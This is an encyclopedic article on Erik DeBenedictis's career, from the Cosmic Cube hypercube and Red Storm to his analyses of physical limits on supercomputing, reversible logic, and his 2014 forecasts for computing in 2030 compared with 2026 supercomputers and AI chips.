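# Erik DeBenedictis: Career and Published Work on the Limits and Future of Computing

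## Education and work before Sandia

Erik P. DeBenedictis is an American computer engineer who has worked on parallel computers, which split one problem among many processors, and on the energy computing needs. As a graduate student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), he helped design the Cosmic Cube, an early parallel machine. He then worked at Bell Laboratories, several smaller companies, including his own start-up, and Sandia National Laboratories, where he was one of the project leaders of the Red Storm supercomputer. He now works independently as Zettaflops, LLC. For more than twenty years, he has studied how far computers can improve before heat stops further progress, and which circuits could go further.

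According to *Erik DeBenedictis*, a short biography on the website of the 2020 supercomputing conference SC20, DeBenedictis received a doctorate in computer science from Caltech in 1983, then worked at Bell Labs, Ansoft, nCUBE, NetAlive and Sandia, in that order. The subjects of such biographies usually supply the information themselves. Other people's records exist to check his account of the Caltech and Bell Labs years, but there are few or none for some of the later jobs.

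The bibliography page *Erik DeBenedictis* lists his doctoral thesis as *Techniques for Testing Integrated Circuits* and dates it 1982, which is compatible with a degree in 1983. The thesis was not about parallel machines; he worked on the Cosmic Cube as a separate project at the same time.

### The Cosmic Cube

The machine came out of a collaboration between Charles Seitz, a Caltech computer scientist, and Geoffrey Fox, a physicist whose calculations were too large for any computer he could get. *The Cosmic Cube* (Seitz, 1985) describes it as 64 small computers, or nodes, each with an Intel 8086 processor, a companion chip for arithmetic and 128 kilobytes of memory. The machine was five feet long, drew 700 watts and cost $80,000 to manufacture. It ran five to ten times faster than a VAX-11/780, a common laboratory computer of the day.

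The "cube" in the name refers to the wiring. In a smaller version with eight nodes, numbered in binary from 000 to 111, a wire joins any two nodes whose numbers differ in exactly one digit. Each node therefore has three neighbours (000 connects to 001, 010 and 100), which makes an ordinary cube with a computer at each corner. Joining the matching corners of two such cubes gives 16 nodes with four neighbours each. Two more doublings give the 64-node machine, a six-dimensional "hypercube" in which each node has six neighbours.

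No node could read another node's memory. If a program needed a number stored on another node, the program on that node had to send it in a message, and messages between nodes that were not neighbours had to pass through the ones in between. DeBenedictis worked on this problem early. *Homogeneous Machine Current Stuff* (DeBenedictis, Seitz and Athas, 1982), a notebook, includes his January 1982 memo on routing. Under his rule, each node compares its own number with the destination's, finds the leftmost digit that differs, and forwards the message along the wire for that digit. In the eight-node cube, a message from 001 to 110 goes to 101, then 111, then 110.

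Such a network can deadlock if every node is holding messages for a neighbour whose buffers are also full. DeBenedictis argued that his rule prevents this. The rule corrects the last digit only after all the others, so a message that arrives over a last-digit wire has reached its destination. The program there will eventually accept it, so last-digit wires always clear. A message that arrives over a middle-digit wire has either reached its destination or needs one more hop over a last-digit wire, so middle-digit wires clear as well. The same reasoning extends to the first digit, and to all six digits in the full machine. For this to work, programmers must make sure that a program keeps accepting incoming messages while it waits for buffer space to send.

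It is less certain that the finished machine used exactly this scheme, since Seitz credits the operating system code to Bill Athas, Reese Faucette and Mike Newton. He credits the hardware's logical design, or how the circuits fit together, to DeBenedictis and Athas. According to the less specific biographical note in Muehlhauser (2014), an interview titled *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing*, DeBenedictis "worked on the hardware" as a graduate student and postdoc. Seitz traces the hypercube plan, the speed of the wires and the organisation of the operating system's basic functions to simulations by another student, Charles Lang. Caltech's *Cosmic Cubism*, a magazine article from March 1984, lists DeBenedictis as one of five students who developed the ideas with Seitz.

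The technical plan that DeBenedictis and Seitz wrote in January 1982 explains why each node had a large memory. Caltech researchers had studied an earlier design, the tree machine, whose processors held only about a thousand bytes each. Loading a problem into it and unloading the answer tended to take as long as solving the problem. Fewer processors with more memory would spend more of their time computing. The plan's budget of $76,800 for the 64 processors proved about right, but the work took longer than planned. DeBenedictis and colleagues expected a working 64-node machine in October 1982, but it went into use a year later. They expected a 1,024-node machine in October 1983, but it was still only planned in March 1984.

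Later supercomputers kept passing messages because the usual alternative, one large memory shared by all processors, needs a switching network between the processors and the memory. That network delays every access and scales badly as processors are added. In a message-passing machine, each processor sits next to its own memory, and only data that another node needs has to travel. Seitz conjectured that shared memory would work better for tens of processors and message passing for hundreds or thousands. Programmers of message-passing machines had to divide up their problems by hand, because nobody knew how to convert old sequential programs automatically. This was manageable for many scientific problems, and a typical program ran about 50 times faster on 64 nodes than on one.

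According to the biographical note in the interview, the Cosmic Cube is "considered the ancestor of most of today's supercomputers". That is fair if "ancestor" refers to its design of separate computers exchanging messages, which can also work over networks other than the Cosmic Cube's hypercube. The IT History Society's biography of Seitz also traces today's clusters of ordinary workstations and PCs to this architecture. The note's statement that the machine ran for more than a decade after DeBenedictis left Caltech is based on his own account.

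### Bell Labs and the first Gordon Bell award

DeBenedictis moved to Bell Labs in Holmdel, New Jersey, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, which built its own experimental hypercube in 1984. There he was interested in making such machines easier to program. Their messages arrive in an unpredictable order, which people find hard to reason about. In *Multiprocessor Architectures are Converging* (1988), he described the difficulty in terms of states. If one message-handling procedure can be in P states and another in Q, the two together may be in as many as P × Q. Ordinary subroutines avoid this multiplication of states because a programmer can write and test each one alone. He therefore wanted to confine the unpredictable part to a small set of ready-made tools and let programmers write everything else as conventional code.

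The best illustration is a circuit simulator, which he had worked through a year earlier in *Protocol-Based Multiprocessors*. The program uses the present voltage on every wire of a chip to compute the voltages at the next instant. If one circuit element updates a wire before its neighbour has read the old voltage, the neighbour's result is wrong. A single processor can avoid this by storing two values per wire, old and new, and copying the new over the old once every element has finished.

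The elements are spread over many processors, and DeBenedictis made each wire a queue. The element that drives the wire adds new voltages at one end, and the element that reads it removes them in order from the other, so a fast processor cannot overwrite a value before a slow one has read it. Each queue has a number that is valid across the whole machine. The programmer does not have to write the messages that carry the voltages.

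This simulator, or one very like it, was entered in the first Gordon Bell competition, which the computer engineer Gordon Bell paid for himself. The 1987 awards were for speed-up, the time a problem takes on one processor divided by the time it takes on all processors. *The Gordon Bell Awards for 1987*, the judges' report by Dongarra, Karp and Kennedy, confirms the claim in DeBenedictis's biographical note. A group from Yale, Bell Labs and Caltech that included Fox and, in the judges' spelling, "Erik Benedictus" won second place and $300. A team from Sandia, his future employer, won first place and $1,000 with speed-ups from 400 to over 600 on 1,024 processors.

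The group entered three programs:

| Program | Speed-up | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| Physics calculation of the force between quarks | 458 | 512 |
| Matrix routine | 98 | not stated |
| Circuit simulation | 39 | 127 |

The judges wrote that the circuit simulation used queues to give each element the correct input voltage. That is the Bell Labs method, so the simulation was probably DeBenedictis's part of the entry.

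SC16's later list, *ACM Gordon Bell Prize Recognizes Top Accomplishments in Running Science Apps* (2016), calls the same award an "Honorable Mention". Its compilers worked from old press releases and invited corrections. "Second place" is accurate, since the judges used that term at the time, though they also discussed the group under the heading "Honorable Mentions". The contest was small, with only six entries that met the rules, and another entrant, Robert Chervin, received a larger special award of $500.

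The group's most impressive number was also in some doubt. Karp (1988), the chief judge, wrote in a March 1988 email in *Gordon Bell Awards* that the matrix routine was ineligible. He added that the judges might also have disqualified the quark calculation if they had needed to decide, because such programs can run with almost no interaction between processors. The published report weakens that worry, since it describes processors synchronising at each step and exchanging data on every sweep. Of the three speed-ups, Karp called only the speed-up of 39 eligible without reservation.

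### Ansoft, nCUBE and NetAlive

For Ansoft, now Ansys, there is only the company's name in the SC20 biography, with no dates and no description of the job.

The nCUBE work is better documented. nCUBE made the 1,024-processor hypercube on which the Sandia team had won, and DeBenedictis helped write system software that let its processors and disks exchange data in parallel. DeBenedictis and Johnson explained the problem in *I/O for TFLOPS Supercomputers* (1993), using an 8 × 8 pixel image as an example. Four processors each hold one quarter of the image, a 4 × 4 square. Two disks store the image in eight-byte strips, one row per strip, with the rows alternating between the disks. Each processor's square is therefore split across both disks, and each strip contains data from two processors.

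In their solution, the program and the disk system each described its own layout to the operating system, which worked out where every byte should go and sent it there directly. Neither side needed to know the other's layout. A program that described nothing got the default, "no distribution, one processor", so ordinary Unix programs ran unchanged. The method became part of version 3.0 of nCUBE's system software. A bibliographer who annotated an earlier account, *nCUBE Parallel I/O Software* (DeBenedictis and del Rosario, 1992), found the Unix-compatible interface interesting but thought the method needed extending to complex formats.

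In the 1993 paper, DeBenedictis identifies himself as president of Scalable Computing, a firm in Redwood City, California, that neither of his short biographies mentions. He may have done some of the nCUBE work as an outside contractor. Later, or possibly at the same time, he ran NetAlive, Inc., which developed information management software for desktop computers and wireless systems. His own account, the only source on NetAlive, places the company in the 1990s.

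### FLOPS, heat and reversible logic

His later work depends on a few ideas about speed and heat. Supercomputer speed is measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of decimal numbers) per second. The Cosmic Cube reached 3 million FLOPS. Speeds of modern machines require the prefixes peta (10^15), exa (10^18) and zetta (10^21).

Much of the growth came from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. People often extend it to computation per dollar. Gordon Moore also wrote in 1965 that smaller components could run faster for the same power per unit of area, but that prediction failed. DeBenedictis recalled in the interview with Muehlhauser that he put his finger on an 8086 processor in 1981 and found it no warmer than anything else. By 2014 a processor needed a heat sink to carry away 50 to 200 watts.

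The heat comes from the way CMOS, the standard transistor circuit, represents a bit. A wire at the supply voltage V means 1, and a wire at zero volts means 0. The wire has capacitance C, so charging it stores ½CV² of energy. The transistors turn that amount into heat every time the signal changes, as DeBenedictis (2019) explained in *Quantum Computer Control using Novel, Hybrid Semiconductor-Superconductor Electronics*. For a wire of one femtofarad (10^-15 farads) at one volt, the loss is 5 × 10^-16 joules per change.

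Such energies are naturally measured in units of kT, Boltzmann's constant times absolute temperature, which is about 4 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. The example wire loses about 120,000 kT per change. Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information, is far lower at kT ln 2, or about 0.7 kT.

An AND gate erases information because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. The Toffoli gate has three inputs, a, b and c. It passes a and b through and flips c only if both are 1. With c set to 0, the third output is the AND of a and b:

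| Inputs a, b | AND gate | Toffoli gate, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Every row in the last column is different, so a second Toffoli gate can always restore the inputs. Nothing has been erased, so Landauer's limit does not apply. The extra outputs do accumulate, however, and deleting them would generate heat, so a reversible computer has to copy out its answer and then run the calculation backwards. Reversible logic alone does not remove the larger loss, because a Toffoli gate made of ordinary CMOS still turns ½CV² into heat whenever a signal changes.

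## Sandia: Red Storm and the physical limits of supercomputers

From 2002, DeBenedictis helped lead the Red Storm project, a supercomputer that Cray built for Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. The machine was part of ASCI, the US Department of Energy's programme for simulating nuclear weapons on ever faster computers. Red Storm had more than 10,000 nodes and a peak speed of 40 teraflops (40 trillion floating-point operations per second). Like the Cosmic Cube, it used mass-market processors that exchanged messages.

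The use of mass-market processors in supercomputers had become controversial again. Japan's Earth Simulator had the same peak speed as Red Storm but used about 5,000 vector processors designed for scientific work. It ran three large scientific problems at 37% to 65% of its peak, far better than anyone had reported for a machine built from mass-market processors. In *Architectural specification for massively parallel computers*, Brightwell, Camp, DeBenedictis and four colleagues argued that mass-market processors were still the better buy, because a huge consumer market paid for their development. Cray was still building Red Storm, so they based their comparison on benchmarks of similar processors and a model of the finished machine.

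A computer with more parts fails more often. If one power supply fails every N hours on average, a machine with 10,000 of them has a failure every N/10,000 hours. The team wanted a typical large job to run for 100 hours without failing. It also wanted major programs to achieve at least half their ideal speed-up on the full machine, and it kept everyday functions such as email and text editing off the compute nodes.

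### The speed of light against cooling

While Cray was building Red Storm, DeBenedictis asked how much such machines could improve before reaching physical limits. His answer, in *Taking ASCI Supercomputing to the End Game* (2004), starts from how a physical simulation runs. The program divides a region of space into cells and distributes them among the nodes. In each time step, every node updates its own cells using the values of neighbouring cells. All the nodes must then combine their results into a shared value, such as the largest change anywhere in the region, before the next step can begin.

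To reach that agreement, a signal must cross the machine and return. In a cube with edges of length L, the longest path is the diagonal, √3 × L, so the exchange takes at least 2√3 × L/c, where c is the speed of light. This favours a small machine. Heat, however, leaves only through the surface. If the coolant can remove C watts per square metre, the machine's power must not exceed 6 × L² × C, which favours a large one. (The report prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

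The best machine is therefore the smallest one that can be cooled. Each time step lasts for a time proportional to L, and the surface can shed heat at a rate proportional to L², so the heat removed per step grows as L³. The heat produced per step grows with the number of cells, n, so L must grow as n^(1/3). Run time per step also grows as n^(1/3), and power grows as n^(2/3). A simulation with 1,000 times as many cells needs a machine ten times as wide that draws 100 times the power, and each step takes ten times as long.

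Under conventional theory, a parallel computer could do such a step in time proportional to log n, which grows far more slowly. According to DeBenedictis, that theory described machines nobody could build at large sizes.

The result conflicted with ASCI's planning. The programme expected each generation of computers to halve the time step and the spacing between cells in all three dimensions, which requires 16 times as much computation. ASCI counted on Moore's law to let a machine of the same size finish in the same time. At the physical limit, each generation would take four times as long, on a machine with eight times the volume and four times the power.

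The coolant matters a great deal near the limit. DeBenedictis estimated that air could remove 45 kilowatts of heat per square metre and water over 60,000. In one example, components that would fit in a 10-centimetre cube had to be spread through a cube 300 metres on a side for air to cool them. But the coolant made little difference to the most cost-effective designs, which stayed well short of the limit. Those designs had storage for 100 to 50,000 numbers per arithmetic unit, compared with about 125 million in the usual ASCI machine.

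He also proposed a chip for these machines. Memory fills a chip's area but uses little power, while a small area of busy logic can use all the power available to the chip. A chip could be mostly memory and still have room for several kinds of processor, as long as they were not all on at once. An ordinary microprocessor would run most of the program's code, and more efficient units would do the heavy arithmetic.

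### How fast a $100 million computer could be

The 2004 report put the limit on supercomputer performance somewhere between exaflops and zettaflops. DeBenedictis worked out a more definite figure in *Reversible Logic for Supercomputing* (2005), which grew out of material for a workshop on extreme supercomputing in Santa Fe in October 2004. A second workshop, Frontiers of Extreme Computing, followed in 2005.

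Landauer's limit concerns energy, but laboratories budget in dollars, so DeBenedictis used Red Storm to relate a supercomputer's power to its cost. Red Storm cost $100 million and drew 2 megawatts, of which only 750 kilowatts reached the processor chips; the rest went to power converters, communications, fans and other equipment. He assumed that a $100 million machine would always put about 750 kilowatts into logic, and that this power would scale with cost. A $1 million university computer would therefore get about 7.5 kilowatts, and a $10 billion international project about 75 megawatts.

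The calculation then works from both ends. It goes down from Landauer's limit, dividing by one inefficiency after another, and up from Red Storm, multiplying by the improvements still to come:

| Step | Purpose-built logic | Microprocessors | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 kW divided by kT ln 2 | 2 × 10^26 logic operations per second | – | Physics |
| Divide by 20,000 logic operations per FLOP | 10 zettaflops | – | Engineering data |
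| Divide by 4 for manufacturing margin | 2.5 zettaflops | 20 exaflops | His estimate |
| Divide by 100 for thermal noise | 25 exaflops | 200 petaflops | CMOS does not recover signal energy |
| *Gap of about 6 times* | | | |
| Multiply by 4 for better devices after 2016 | 4 exaflops | 32 petaflops | His estimate |
| Multiply by 100 for smaller transistors by 2016 | 1 exaflops | 8 petaflops | Industry roadmap |
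| Multiply by 2 for lower supply voltage | – | 80 teraflops | Industry roadmap |
| Red Storm | – | 40 teraflops | Contract |

The two columns differ by a factor of 125. A microprocessor of the time used only about 1% of its power for floating-point arithmetic and the rest for tasks such as fetching instructions and managing memory. A chip containing only arithmetic units would avoid that overhead but could not run ordinary programs. The roadmap in the last column is the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the chip industry's shared forecast of its progress.

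DeBenedictis assumed both factors of 4 and the fixed ratio of watts to dollars. He wrote that he could not cite any authority for the manufacturing margin. His rounding has a smaller effect. Dividing 750 kilowatts by kT ln 2 gives about 2.6 × 10^26, and using that figure would raise every limit below it by about 30%.

The factor of 100 for noise is better supported, and DeBenedictis had worked it out the year before. Heat makes electrons jostle at random, and a jolt big enough to push a wire past the threshold between 0 and 1 causes an error. A 100-exaflops computer that runs for ten years performs about 7 × 10^32 logic operations, so errors must be rarer than one in that many operations. DeBenedictis calculated the chance of an error per operation at about 10^-29 for a signal of 63 kT and 10^-45 for one of 100 kT. A reliable signal therefore needs roughly 100 times the energy of Landauer's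 limit, and CMOS loses all of that energy.

An analogue circuit that represented a whole 64-bit number as one voltage would, in theory, need 1/30,000 of the energy of a digital circuit, but reading so precise a voltage would take about three hours because of the uncertainty principle. Tolerating errors and correcting them with spare circuits seemed likely to increase power use.

In theory, a reversible floating-point unit would lose only 64 of its 20,000 units of gate energy, the amount it used to save its 64-bit answer. But a small reversible multiplier that other researchers had built recovered only about 75% of its energy. At that rate, a full floating-point unit would lose 5,064 units, reducing the loss only about fourfold. DeBenedictis left reversible logic out of his projections in 2004. It became his main subject a year later because he had found a proposed device with much lower losses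 and a problem that seemed to need reversible logic.

### A zettaflops for the climate

To justify the cost of developing reversible logic, DeBenedictis needed a problem that clearly required more than 25 exaflops, and he chose climate modelling. Modelling the Earth's interior from earthquake waves would need about 1 exaflops, which exceeded his limit of 200 petaflops for microprocessors, but he expected critics to reply that purpose-built CMOS chips could do this with less risk.

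An earlier study of US climate research had listed how much more computation a proper model would need. DeBenedictis multiplied its factors together, starting from a model that ran at about 10 gigaflops (10^10 FLOPS):

| Improvement | Factor | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finer grid, for regional detail | 10,000 | 100 teraflops |
| Processes missing from the model | 100 | 10 petaflops |
| Better treatment of existing processes | 100 | 1 exaflops |
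| Longer runs | 100 | 100 exaflops |
| Repeated runs with different scenarios | 10 | 1 zettaflops |

His version of the atmospheric model shrinks the cells from 150 kilometres across to 15 and raises the number of layers from 30 to 300. It tracks 100 chemicals, resolves clouds on a finer grid within each cell, and covers 10,000 years instead of 100 so that the climate can stabilise.

The zettaflops requirement is less certain than the table suggests. The study gave a range of 1,000 to 100,000 for the first factor, and DeBenedictis used the midpoint. With the full range, the requirement falls between 100 exaflops and 10 zettaflops. Even the low end exceeds his limit for CMOS at this budget, but by his own scaling a $10 billion machine made of purpose-built CMOS could reach 2.5 zettaflops. His case for reversible logic therefore depends on a budget of about $100 million.

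To design the machine, he wrote a program that started with the most ambitious climate model and scaled it down in small steps. For each model, it tried different numbers of cells per processor, power levels and numbers of processors per chip. It rejected any design that overheated, cost too much, ran too slowly or did not fit on the chip, and printed the first one that passed.

The devices were molecular quantum-dot cellular automata, which a group at Notre Dame was studying. The position of a charge in a molecule represents a bit, and electrical repulsion passes the bit to the next molecule. They were the only new devices he found with both good enough data and performance. The projected loss, a theoretical figure, was 1.2 × 10^-24 joules per operation, about 1/500 of Landauer's limit at the operating temperature of 60 kelvin. He acknowledged that nobody had yet built and measured a device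 that beat the limit.

The computer would need to be reversible only within each instruction. A processor instruction takes thousands of gate operations but usually changes only one stored number and the program's current position. If all those operations are reversible, erasing those few bits at the end adds little heat. He allowed a factor of 2 for the overhead of reversibility, based on ideas he had heard from colleagues but could not find in print.

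The winning design had 77,600 chips with 437,000 small processors each, in a cube 2.3 metres on a side. It could run the fully scaled-up climate model, but only at 325 exaflops, about a third of the zettaflops he was aiming for. Each time step took 260 microseconds. The processors computed for 40 of those and spent most of the rest waiting for one another, the same kind of delay that had dominated in the 2004 report. At that speed, ten scenarios of 10,000 years would take about 16 days.

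The design's advantage over CMOS also depends on where the power is measured. Its logic would use 742 kilowatts, about the same as Red Storm's 750, and on that basis it would be 13 times as fast as the 25-exaflops limit. With refrigeration and other losses, it would draw 7.4 megawatts from the wall, compared with 2 megawatts for Red Storm. Per watt at the wall, the advantage falls to about 3.5 times, although this compares the design's sustained speed with a peak speed for CMOS. The purchase price is also doubtful. The paper gives it as $23.3 million, but at the paper's assumed $9,000 per chip, the chips alone would cost about $700 million.

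DeBenedictis wrote that the specific design was "probably not meaningful", since it came from arbitrary trade-offs. He was more interested in what the two fields would have to do. Climate programmers would have to divide their work among billions of processors, and reversible logic researchers, who tended to accept slow devices to save energy, would have to aim for fast ones.

### The limits and the supercomputers of 2026

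Twenty years later, his limits for CMOS can be compared with real machines. The top ten in the November 2026 TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, were the same as in June (TOP500, 2026). LineShine in Shenzhen, China, ranks first, followed by El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) list LineShine at 2,198 petaflops and 42.2 megawatts, or 52 gigaflops per watt. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists El Capitan at 60.94 gigaflops per watt. The most efficient machine in the June 2026 Green500, TOP500's ranking by energy efficiency, was KAIROS, a small French system, at 73.28 gigaflops per watt.

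Scaled to Red Storm's 2 megawatts, they compare with his figures as follows:

| | Petaflops at 2 MW |
|---|---|
| Red Storm (peak) | 0.04 |
| His projection from industry plans, microprocessors | 32 |
| LineShine | 104 |
| El Capitan | 122 |
| KAIROS | 147 |
| His noise limit, microprocessors | 200 |
| His noise limit, purpose-built logic | 25,000 |

All three beat the projection by a factor of three or more and remain below both noise limits. Changes in processor design could explain why they beat it, even if transistors improved no more than he expected. El Capitan and KAIROS use accelerators, chips that devote much more of their circuitry to arithmetic than a microprocessor of 2005 did, so they belong somewhere between his two columns. LineShine does too, to a lesser degree. It has no separate accelerators, but Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC'26*, notes that its processors have vector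 and matrix instructions, which perform many arithmetic operations at once. A future machine could pass 200 petaflops at 2 megawatts by cutting the overhead further, without breaking any physical limit.

Scaling by wall power also overstates how well the new machines perform relative to the limits. The limits assume 750 kilowatts of logic, which was 37.5% of Red Storm's power. LineShine's processors have a peak of 60.3 teraflops at 690 watts each, so they account for roughly three quarters of the machine's power. About 1,090 of them could run on 750 kilowatts, for a combined peak of 66 petaflops, which is twice DeBenedictis's projection and a third of the noise limit for microprocessors.

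His calculation also starts from Red Storm's peak speed, while the TOP500 ranks computers by their measured speed on Linpack, a test that solves a large set of equations. LineShine reaches 80% of its peak on Linpack but far less on HPCG, a test that has to move much more data for each calculation. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists LineShine at 22 petaflops and El Capitan at 17.4, about 1% of their Linpack speeds. The climate model was supposed to sustain a zettaflops on real work. Even at its Linpack speed, LineShine is about 450 times too slow for that, and it uses 21 times as much power as Red Storm.

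## Forecasts for 2030 and IEEE Rebooting Computing

In 2014, Luke Muehlhauser interviewed DeBenedictis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. DeBenedictis's 2005 paper covered the ultimate limits of CMOS supercomputers. Muehlhauser asked how much computing a dollar would buy by 2030 and what obstacles there might be. DeBenedictis gave specific numbers, most of which can now be checked.

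### Whether Moore's law had already ended

In 2014, chip engineers were worried about "dark silicon", the part of a chip that has to stay switched off to keep the chip from overheating. DeBenedictis argued that acknowledging this problem meant admitting that Moore's law was over. He counted Moore's failed 1965 prediction about power per unit of area as part of the law, and under that definition every processor with a heat sink violates it.

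Muehlhauser objected that computation per dollar had kept rising until at least early 2011, when engineers already knew about dark silicon. DeBenedictis accepted this but said it was a different trend. He judged from a graph by the economist William Nordhaus that computer speed had been growing exponentially since about 1935, 30 years before Moore's paper. Chip makers had recently kept computation per dollar rising by putting several processor cores on each chip, which helps only if the software can use them all.

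This argument is mostly about the name "Moore's law", which DeBenedictis thought the industry kept redefining so that it stayed true. He and Muehlhauser also disagreed about why chip makers stopped raising clock speeds. DeBenedictis said customers had rebelled against chips that drew more than 200 watts. Muehlhauser had heard that manufacturers chose multiple cores themselves, as the quickest way to keep the trend going.

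DeBenedictis answered with old editions of the ITRS, the semiconductor industry's roadmap. The 2005 edition projected a clock rate of 28.4 gigahertz for 2014. The 2007 edition cut this to 7.9 gigahertz and cited a limit of 200 watts per chip. Chips on sale in 2014 ran at 4 gigahertz. These numbers are good evidence that the roadmap's editors were slow to accept the power limit, but weaker evidence that customers forced the change, since chip designers could have seen the problem before the editors did.

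### Ten routes to further gains

DeBenedictis credited the shrinking of transistors with a 10^12-fold increase in computation per dollar between 1965 and 2020. For the years after that, he listed ten routes, each worth a factor of perhaps 10 to 100:

| Kind of change | Routes |
|---|---|
| Less waste in ordinary computing | More efficient processors; better compilers and languages; algorithms with fewer steps |
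| More hardware, or a better arrangement of it | More parallelism; accelerators; denser and three-dimensional chips; optical links |
| Different basic parts | New devices such as memristors; gates that use less energy, eventually reversible ones; brain-like computers without ordinary gates |

If each of the ten routes gives 1½ orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 30, together they give a factor of 10^15. That is 1,000 times the gain from the whole run of Moore's law.

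Multiplying the factors is valid only if the routes provide independent gains, and several of them overlap. DeBenedictis attributed 75% to 90% of the energy of a logic operation to the wires between gates. If three-dimensional chips and optical links eliminated that energy, the total would fall by a factor of 4 to 10, but the list gives those two routes a combined factor of 100 to 10,000. His example of a better compiler was one that runs ordinary programs on graphics processors (GPUs), which are accelerators that get their speed from parallelism, so the compiler, accelerator and parallelism routes partly describe the same gain. The gain from better gates also can't be multiplied by the gain from a computer that has no gates.

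If only half the routes were independent, the same average would still leave room for an improvement of about 10^7.5, or 30 million, times. DeBenedictis allowed for some routes failing, and he warned that particular uses, such as climate modelling, might benefit from only a few of them. He also expected progress to cost more, because investors would have to back many separate technologies instead of one.

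### The forecasts for 2030

Most of his forecasts depend on the energy of a logic operation, which he put at about 50,000 kT in 2014, including the wires. Lowering the supply voltage to 0.3 volts would in principle cut this tenfold. He expected other problems to limit the gain to a factor of 5, so the energy would level off at 10,000 kT. A new approach, possibly adiabatic circuits, would then bring another factor of 5 by 2030. The total 25-fold improvement would be "really disappointing" to people who expected ten doublings, a 1,024-fold improvement.

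For supercomputers he started from Titan, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that cost $97 million and ran at 17.5 petaflops.

| | 2014 | Forecast for 2030 | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per logic operation | 50,000 kT | 2,000 kT | The voltage cut has not happened |
| FLOPS per dollar, top supercomputers | 181 million | 4.5 billion, or 18 billion with better architecture | 3 billion |
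| FLOPS per dollar, machines for artificial general intelligence | – | Perhaps 181 billion | 56 to 225 billion, depending on precision |
| Reversible computing | A promising circuit | Demonstration below 1 kT "in a few years" | Reached by a simple circuit, apparently not by general logic |
| Total power use of computers | – | No substantial rise | US data centres tripled their use by 2023 |

The energy forecast is the hardest to check, because supercomputer makers do not publish the energy of an average gate. Processors still run at roughly 0.7 volts or more, so the main saving he counted on has not happened, but El Capitan performs about 28 times as many operations per joule as Titan did. That gain combines smaller transistors with changes in processor and memory design, and is not just the result of a switch to accelerators, since both machines use GPUs. Dividing 50,000 kT by 28 would therefore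 not give the energy of a gate.

His supercomputer forecast looks good. The US Department of Energy announced a $600 million contract for El Capitan in 2019, and the machine's measured speed is 1.809 exaflops, which works out to 3 billion FLOPS per dollar. That is 17 times the figure for Titan, which was 12 years older. Another six years at that pace would give about 12 billion in 2030, between his two figures. Adjusting for inflation would make the improvement larger.

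DeBenedictis had also said that progress might stall until designers balanced arithmetic with memory. El Capitan reaches 1% of its Linpack speed on the memory-heavy HPCG test, which suggests that they have not done so. His forecast in FLOPS per dollar does not capture this weakness.

### AI chips and electricity

DeBenedictis thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do the full range of human mental work, might get 1,000 times more computation per dollar by 2030. Supercomputers calculate with 64-bit numbers fetched from distant memory, while synapses work slowly and imprecisely with locally stored information. Hardware specialised for learning could therefore drop much of the supercomputer's costly precision. He suggested either a GPU "with special data types and data layout" or a brain-like machine made of new devices such as memristors.

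The AI industry took the GPU route. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2024 that the company's Blackwell chips would cost $30,000 to $40,000 each. At the higher price, Nvidia's specifications for the B200, one of those chips, work out as follows:

| Size of number | Billion FLOPS per dollar |
|---|---|
| 64 bits | 0.9 |
| 16 bits | 56 |
| 8 bits | 112 |
| 4 bits | 225 |

DeBenedictis did not specify a numerical precision. At 4 bits, which suits running a trained model better than training one, the chip already exceeds his figure of 181 billion. At 16 bits it reaches about a third of that figure, and at 64 bits it is worse value than El Capitan. The chip figures are based on bare-chip prices, and a working system also needs networking, cooling and other processors. Still, he was right that specialisation would bring much larger gains to AI than to conventional supercomputing.

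He also expected such computers to count as AI machines, not top-end supercomputers. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that only 27 new systems entered the November 2026 TOP500, the fewest in its history. Meanwhile, AI companies were building at record speed. In *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, 翁 (2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's installed AI chips equal more than 15 million Nvidia H100s and that the amount added each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year.

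This growth contradicted his forecast for electricity. Partly because of green initiatives, he did "not imagine" that computers' total power use would rise substantially. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres used 58 terawatt-hours in 2014 and 176 in 2023. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity. These figures exclude phones and desktop computers, so they do not measure his total exactly, but he plainly did not anticipate growth on this scale.

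Others erred in the opposite direction. Shalf (2017), a computer architect at Lawrence Berkeley, presented a projection in which computing would use about 20% of the world's primary energy by 2030 if its efficiency did not improve. The mistake in DeBenedictis's forecast also affects his estimate that the world's total computing capacity would grow 25-fold, because he applied his efficiency gain to a constant supply of power.

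### Computing below 1 kT

In 2014, DeBenedictis knew of a researcher in New York, probably Vasili Semenov of Stony Brook University, whose superconducting circuit ran below 1 kT and might become a logic circuit after another couple of versions of the chip. In *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* (2016), DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues put the measured loss in Semenov's circuit at about 1/3 kT per device and wrote that they had no complete working example of the learning device they wanted to build from it. In 2019, Takeuchi and colleagues in Japan reported a loss of 24 kT per junction in a working eight-bit superconducting adder.

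The 2016 work also weakens the test he had proposed. He had said in the interview that computing below 1 kT would be impossible without reversible logic, so a measurement in that range would prove that reversible computing worked. But Landauer's minimum depends on how much information an operation erases on average, which is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the possible states before the operation minus the entropy afterwards. In an example from Landauer's 1961 paper, a three-bit circuit starts in any of eight equally likely states. The operation lowers the entropy from 2.08 to 1.26, so it must release at least 0.82 kT, which is below the 1 kT threshold.

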